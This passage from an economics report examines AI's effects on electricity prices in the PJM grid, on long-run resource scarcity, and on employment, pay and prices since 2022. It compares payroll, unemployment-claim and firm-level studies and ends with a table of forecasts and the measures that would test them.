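AI's demand for resources is easiest to see in electricity. Data centres use about 4.5% of US electricity, and researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expect that share to reach 9.5% to 15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*).

The best price evidence comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and in Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants to be available in a future year and sets the price by auction. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year from June 2024. It rose to $269.92 for the next year and was between $325 and $334 for each of the three after that, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). A plant credited with 500 megawatts would earn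 about $59 million a year for its availability, up from about $5 million. Temporary price caps prevented a larger rise.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion of the charges from the last four auctions, or 46% of the total, to data centres (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). But these charges are only one part of the wholesale price of electricity.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Rise |
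|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Availability of power plants | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Monitoring Analytics calculates that the 2026 total would have been $11.11 lower without data centres' effect on the auctions, so that effect can account for at most 29% of the rise. Most of the rest came from energy, largely because it cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January. Without January, the 2026 average for energy would have been about $52.

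Data centres' true share could be higher, because the estimate leaves out their effect on energy and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026). AI's share is lower than that of data centres as a whole, because data centres also store photographs and run ordinary websites.

Households may be affected much less than these figures suggest. A Georgia Tech study of some US counties, cited in the consultancy E3's report *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), found only a small average rise in retail prices after the first data centre arrived. One reason is that a large customer also helps to pay for the grid. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, which works out at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that adds 25% to demand and $10 million to the annual cost would lower that to 8.8 cents, but if it added $40 million,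 the cost would rise to 11.2 cents.

### A construction boom or lasting scarcity

Much of the increase in PJM's prices reflects data centres that don't exist yet. According to Utility Dive, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost in the auction for the year starting in June 2027, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centres that hadn't been built.

Those forecasts are now falling. PJM had planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of new supply separately, but analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said it might need as little as 630 megawatts after utilities lowered their forecasts (Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). Later in November, the market monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction, which they said could cost customers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland (2026), *PJM urged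 to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from forecast*).

Uncertain forecasts can also prolong a shortage. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but the State of New Jersey's report finds that investors are reluctant because they can't tell how much electricity data centres will need or how PJM will change its rules. Monitoring Analytics wants data centres to buy their supply in a separate auction. That would make them pay for any shortage they cause and give investors a better idea of real demand.

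A useful test for equipment and materials is whether a data centre needs them once or repeatedly. Suppose a region builds ten data centres a year for ten years and then stops. Each needs one large transformer, which lasts 30 years, and one set of memory chips, which lasts five years.

| What the region buys | Last year of building | Average year long afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 10 | About 3 |
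| Sets of memory chips | 20 | 20 |
| Electricity, in data-centre years | About 100 | 100 |

Transformer sales fall by two-thirds when construction stops, while sales of memory chips and electricity hold up. Most of the copper is in the wiring and power equipment, so demand for copper would fall along with transformer sales. Forecasters should therefore be especially wary of treating a high price for power equipment as permanent.

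Prices also depend on how quickly supply can grow. Manufacturers can add transformer and memory factories within a few years, but a new copper mine often takes more than a decade. Copper could therefore stay expensive for most of a short boom, and the new mines might open just as demand falls. Memory chips will probably not stay scarce for decades even if demand holds up, because manufacturers can keep adding factories.

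The same applies to computing. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* shows that the owners of a fixed stock of chips earn a rent only while customers want more computation than the chips can deliver. The high rental price of old H100 chips shows that demand exceeds capacity now, but more efficient software could end the shortage even if no more chips were made.

### Who gains in the long run

One position is that scarce raw materials will limit growth even if machines can do all work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) adds a fixed resource, called minerals or matter, to a model in which machines gradually take over all work. Each additional machine then has less of the resource to work with and earns a lower return, until building more is no longer worthwhile and growth stops. Wages also start to fall at an earlier stage of automation than they would without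 the fixed resource.

In that version of the model, resource owners keep a constant share of income, as in the middle row of the first table. Their share can grow only if the elasticity of substitution is below one. Two centuries of substitution make that doubtful for most individual metals, but it is more plausible for land in the most popular cities.

The other position is that AI will expand the supply of resources too. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes an economy in which people can reproduce every input and technology keeps accelerating, so no fixed input limits growth. Restrepo also expects advanced AI to help expand the supply of land and energy, and most income to go to the owners of computers. Research could lead to better ways to extract metals, and robots could build solar farms and work in mines too dangerous for people.

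The first example shows how much this could change. The elasticity is 0.5 and produced inputs grow tenfold in every row.

| Growth in the resource | Resource's share of income | Price of one unit of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 48 times as high |
| Twofold | 21% | 17 times as high |
| Tenfold | 5% | Unchanged |

Doubling the supply therefore removes almost two-thirds of the price rise, but the price stays constant only if the supply grows as fast as everything else. Energy supply could keep growing that fast for a long time. Sunlight brings roughly 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as people use, so energy use could grow by 10% a year for about 90 years before reaching that limit. Panels, cables and building permits will limit supply much sooner. For land near a city centre, robots can build towers and tunnels more cheaply, but construction still needs permission.

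The effect on a household depends on what it owns. Restrepo shows that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise even if scarce land pushed wages down, and adds that people own these resources just as they own their labour. But many people own no land. A plumber who rents a flat could lose more to a higher rent than they gain from cheap software, while a plumber who owns their flat would be protected. A government could tax the value of land to share some of the gain, and the tax would not reduce the amount of land.

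## Employment, pay and prices since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so forecasters now have about four years of data to test their predictions. Across the economy, there is no visible loss of jobs to AI. But US employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for the office jobs AI does best, and economists disagree about how much of the decline is due to AI. The predicted changes in pay and prices are harder to find.

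### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the study behind much of the debate, uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and tracks employment in each age group. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for firm-wide changes. Pay had hardly changed, and employment of older workers in the same occupations was stable. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, employment had fallen 20% since late 2022, according to slides that Brynjolfsson and colleagues presented in January 2026.

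In August 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated the study with data up to June. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in other occupations, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. The 19% isn't comparable with the earlier 16%, which came from a more complicated calculation. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

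The gap between age groups arose because employers hired less, not because they dismissed more people. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, and in the states that use Claude most. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude for help with tasks. The age groups may differ because AI is good at what students learn from textbooks, while experienced workers rely more on knowledge from practice.

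However, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18% to 9% when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. It is hard to say which figure is better. The smaller one is closer to AI's effect if the pandemic damaged recent graduates' education, but if AI replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of that effect.

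The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13% in the payroll data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23% and 21%. They disagree mainly on education, health care and public administration. The payroll study is therefore a better guide for a student who wants to work in finance than for one who wants to work in a hospital.

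### A decline that began before ChatGPT

The strongest evidence against blaming AI is that exposed occupations began to do worse months before ChatGPT came out. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025. People in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim than people in jobs like construction, but that advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some later quarters. The risk for exposed occupations then levelled off, although AI was improving and spreading.

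Frank and colleagues found that the change followed interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022. ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect when they left interest rates out of their calculation, but it explained almost nothing more once they included them. Software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that.

The studies disagree partly because they count different people. Unemployment claims come from people who have lost a job. Graduates who never found a first job usually can't claim, so a fall in hiring would barely show up in these records. It is possible that higher interest rates led to dismissals in 2022 and that AI reduced hiring later.

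But Frank and colleagues also studied new graduates, using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that difference also began before ChatGPT. This finding is harder to reconcile with the payroll study.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that employment in exposed jobs was already moving differently from employment in other jobs. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 points took relative employment below its level before the boom.

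Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom therefore probably explain much of the early decline. They are a weaker explanation for 2025 and 2026, when the gap kept growing even though interest rates had stopped rising and then fallen. The LinkedIn data end in December 2024, before most AI systems that can do long tasks alone were released.

Remote work is another possible cause, because many exposed jobs can be done from home, where beginners may learn less. Adjusting for remote work reduced the 18% gap in the payroll data only to about 15%, but economists who used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements found that it explained much more.

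### Why national figures show so little

In an analysis dated 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

This result is compatible with the payroll study, because the affected group is small. The two most exposed fifths of occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample, and that employment fell by 11%. People of this age are less than 10% of all workers in the sample:

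share of all jobs = 0.57 × 0.11 × 0.10 = 0.6%

Even if AI caused the whole fall, it would have removed at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample over three and a half years, and growth in less exposed jobs offset most of that loss. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

A study that looks only at young people can also miss the change if it measures unemployment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. But neither measure counts a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop. Most of the young women who would once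 have become telephone operators also found other work.

### Comparing firms that use AI

Interest rates affect firms whether or not they use AI, so one way to separate the two causes is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. But adopters may have differed from other firms before they adopted it.

*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) uses the chance timing of software reviews to study how GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, affected hiring at 5,414 multinational firms that employ 38% of US programmers. Large firms review their software purchases on a schedule, and some happened to have a review due soon after Copilot came out. Firms that adopted Copilot because of such a review cut their quarterly technical hiring by 29% after one year, mostly in junior jobs that consist largely of coding.

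Copilot had no clear effect on how many people left or on the total number of technical staff. A large change in hiring can have a small effect on the total. If a firm with 1,000 programmers normally hires 30 each quarter, a 29% cut means about nine fewer hires, or less than 1% of its programmers.

Small firms may hire less after adopting AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses Danish records of every monthly wage payment to compare firms with their own earlier growth. By late 2025, firms that had started using AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind their previous path than firms that hadn't. The whole difference came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, which hired less but didn't dismiss more people. These firms employ too few people to affect national totals, and adoption accounts for only about a quarter of the jobs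 lost in Denmark's exposed industries.

In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) make the widest comparison, covering 41 countries, 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records. They infer that a company has adopted AI when it advertises jobs that involve using it, and compare the foreign branches of these companies with similar branches of other companies. A head office often decides for the whole group whether to adopt AI, so conditions in a branch's own country are less likely to explain differences between the branches.

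Their model splits the change in demand for each group of workers into two parts:

change in demand = growth of the whole firm + change in the tasks the firm needs from that group

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment at adopting companies rose 6.7% over five years while junior employment fell 3%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that growth alone would have raised demand for all workers by 2%. The change in tasks would then have added about 4.7 percentage points for senior workers and subtracted about 5 for juniors. AI could reduce the need for junior work in this way even in a firm that is expanding.

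The share of juniors fell by 1.9 percentage points, mainly because companies increased their number of senior workers. Senior workers moved towards occupations exposed to AI, while juniors may have moved away from them. Computer and mathematical jobs grew slightly at companies that adopted AI. A measure of exposure that gives everyone in an occupation the same score would therefore miss the gain for senior workers and the loss for juniors.

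The overall growth at these companies is consistent with the Danish result, because the branches belong to multinational companies and only small adopters fell behind in Denmark. Large companies may be able to sell more when AI makes them more productive, while small ones may use it to avoid hiring. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The table shows why the studies can all be accurate and still point in different directions.

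| Study | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people's employment in more and less exposed jobs | Other causes that affect the same jobs |
| Frank and colleagues | Mainly unemployment claims in exposed and other jobs | People who never get a first job, and the newest AI |
| Yale Budget Lab | AI use and employment across the economy | Changes in small groups |
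| Raymond and Dillon | Firms that adopted Copilot because of a scheduled review with other firms | Small firms, and jobs outside technology |
| Bonin and colleagues | Danish firms with their own earlier growth | Other changes at firms that chose AI |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Branches of adopting and other companies | AI use that never appears in a job advertisement |

Employers' own explanations for job cuts are less reliable than data on employment, pay and prices. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those workers unnecessary.

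### Pay for people who do and don't get the job

US and Danish payroll records both show little change in pay in exposed jobs. This could mean that the opposing effects on expertise described earlier cancel out, or that employers find it easier to stop hiring than to cut salaries. The US figures also leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

Salaries in an occupation can hold steady while people who never get hired into it suffer large losses. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by the subject they studied. It reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI saw their initial employment fall by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

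Suppose 90 of every 100 graduates in a subject used to get office jobs at $60,000 and the other 10 got shop jobs at $35,000. If only 60 now get office jobs and the other 40 work in shops, average earnings fall 13%, from $57,500 to $50,000, although neither job pays any less. A student choosing a course therefore needs to know what everyone who took it earns, as well as what people in the intended occupation earn.

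*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, reaches the opposite conclusion from the payroll study. It finds no effect on employment, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude a lot. The decline was largest among low-paid workers, at 24.3% for service workers. Low-paid workers' wages had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages after the pandemic, so the end of those shortages may explain part of the result.

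### Call centres and freelance work

Call centres are a good place to look for an early fall in demand, because much of the work is answering common questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide employment 5.3% below its peak of December 2023. Employment had grown year on year in every quarter from 2009 until two years ago, and has fallen year on year in all eight quarters since. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

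The Philippines is an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry, which includes call centres, is still growing. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and the industry's association says it added about 60,000 workers that year, or roughly 3%. But the total includes other office work, so it could rise even if call centre employment fell.

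AI may also help workers in poorer countries compete for jobs that used to stay in richer ones. Fortune (2026) cites research in which an early AI translation tool raised international exports on eBay by 17.5%. It also cites an economist who thinks better translation is now making labour easier to trade. If so, an American call-centre worker could lose a job to someone in Manila who uses AI. A single forecast for call-centre jobs across all countries would then overstate losses in the Philippines and understate them in the United States.

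Demand for freelance work can fall faster, because a client can just stop ordering. Two early studies found declines soon after ChatGPT's release. The economists Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that people in the most affected occupations on the freelance site Upwork got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5% less a month than comparable freelancers. A good record on the site didn't protect them. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that advertisements for freelance writing and coding fell 21% within eight months relative to those for work that depends on manual skills.

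In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used firms' payments to freelance sites and AI companies to estimate the cost of replacing human work with AI. Among firms that made the switch, about $4 or $5 of spending on AI replaced $100 of spending on human work. That lower cost limits what freelancers can charge for the same work. Stevens notes that total demand for labour could still rise if firms need more people to run their AI systems.

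Translators faced competition from machines before ChatGPT. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that the number of translators grew more slowly in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that without it, there would have been about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023.

### Electricians, programmers and radiologists

If AI is already making manual skills more valuable than office skills, electricians' pay should be rising faster than average. The table uses US Bureau of Labor Statistics data to show how median pay by occupation changed from May 2022 to May 2024, a period in which consumer prices rose about 7%.

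| Occupation | May 2022 | May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | $60,240 | $62,350 | +3.5% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | $60,090 | $62,970 | +4.8% |
| Software developers | $127,260 | $133,080 | +4.6% |
| Interpreters and translators | $53,640 | $59,440 | +10.8% |
| Customer service representatives | $37,780 | $42,830 | +13.4% |
| All occupations | $46,310 | $49,500 | +6.9% |

The pattern is almost the opposite of the forecast. Translators and customer service workers did better than average, while pay for electricians and plumbers did not keep up with inflation.

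These figures show that pay in the trades had not begun a general rise by the spring of 2024, but they don't refute the forecast. They are early, and they reflect changes slowly because the bureau combines three years of survey answers. They also leave out the self-employed, who include many translators. Workers for low-paid jobs were scarce after the pandemic, which probably helped customer service staff.

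The 32% pay premium on data-centre building sites comes from a construction boom, so it is weak evidence that cheap office work has made electricians more valuable everywhere. Electricians' pay in towns with no data centres nearby would be a better test.

A shortage of workers can be mistaken for an effect of AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because AI would do the work better within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has risen and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month.

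Hinton was largely right that AI would learn to read scans, but radiologists also compare scans with patients' histories and take responsibility for the report. The shortage of radiologists shows that his advice to stop training them was bad. It doesn't show that AI made them more valuable, since demand has grown partly because the population is ageing.

The price of software is even harder to interpret. Companies often change their products, and many have added AI features without charging separately. If a program does twice as much for the same $50 a month, each feature has become cheaper, but the customer's bill hasn't fallen. Anyone looking for a fall in software prices would need to compare products whose features stay the same.

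### How students have responded

Undergraduate enrolment in US computer and information science courses fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects data from colleges. Over two years, enrolment in these courses fell by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students, while undergraduate enrolment in all subjects rose slightly. Press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of junior coding jobs. The fall in graduate courses may also be partly due to a drop in foreign students, who hold many of the places.

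The number of new students has probably fallen much more than total enrolment, because most enrolled students started in earlier years. If every course lasts four years and nobody changes subject, an 18% fall in total enrolment over two years means that this year's first-year class is about 45% smaller than the one two years ago. Some students change subject, so the true figure is probably lower.

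The evidence on whether these students are right is mixed. Frank and colleagues used course descriptions to measure how much of each graduate's education covered skills that language models have. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these skills found their first jobs sooner, and they earned more if they entered a highly exposed occupation. But the job records stop in 2024, and the comparison leaves out people who found no job within three years.

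Most students who start in 2026 will graduate in 2030. If far fewer programmers graduate that year, pay for beginners could recover even if demand doesn't. Forecasters should check the number of graduates before taking a rise in pay as a sign that employers need more programmers.

### Checking the forecasts from here

Some of these forecasts will soon have new figures, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the main payroll results every month. Official pay figures take much longer. The table lists the measure to watch for each forecast.

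| Prediction | Measure that would show it | Reading so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces total employment | Employment of all ages in exposed jobs | No fall; up about 4% in the most exposed fifth from November 2022 to June 2026 |
| Employers need fewer beginners | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs relative to others | 19% behind in June 2026; AI's share of the cause is disputed |
| Experienced workers gain | Senior employment at firms that adopt AI | Up 6.7% over five years in 41 countries |
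| Pay falls for tasks AI takes over | Freelance rates for the same piece of work | Less work and lower earnings; little direct evidence on rates |
| Salaries in exposed jobs fall | Pay for new and existing staff | Little change in US and Danish payroll records; one US study finds slower growth |
| Call centres shrink | Employment by country | Down 5.3% worldwide since December 2023, but Philippine outsourcing is growing |
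| Manual trades gain on office work | Electricians' pay away from data centres | No general rise by May 2024 |
| Software gets cheaper | Price of products with unchanged features | Unclear |
| Students avoid exposed skills | First-year enrolment by subject | Total US undergraduate computing enrolment down more than 12% in autumn 2026 |
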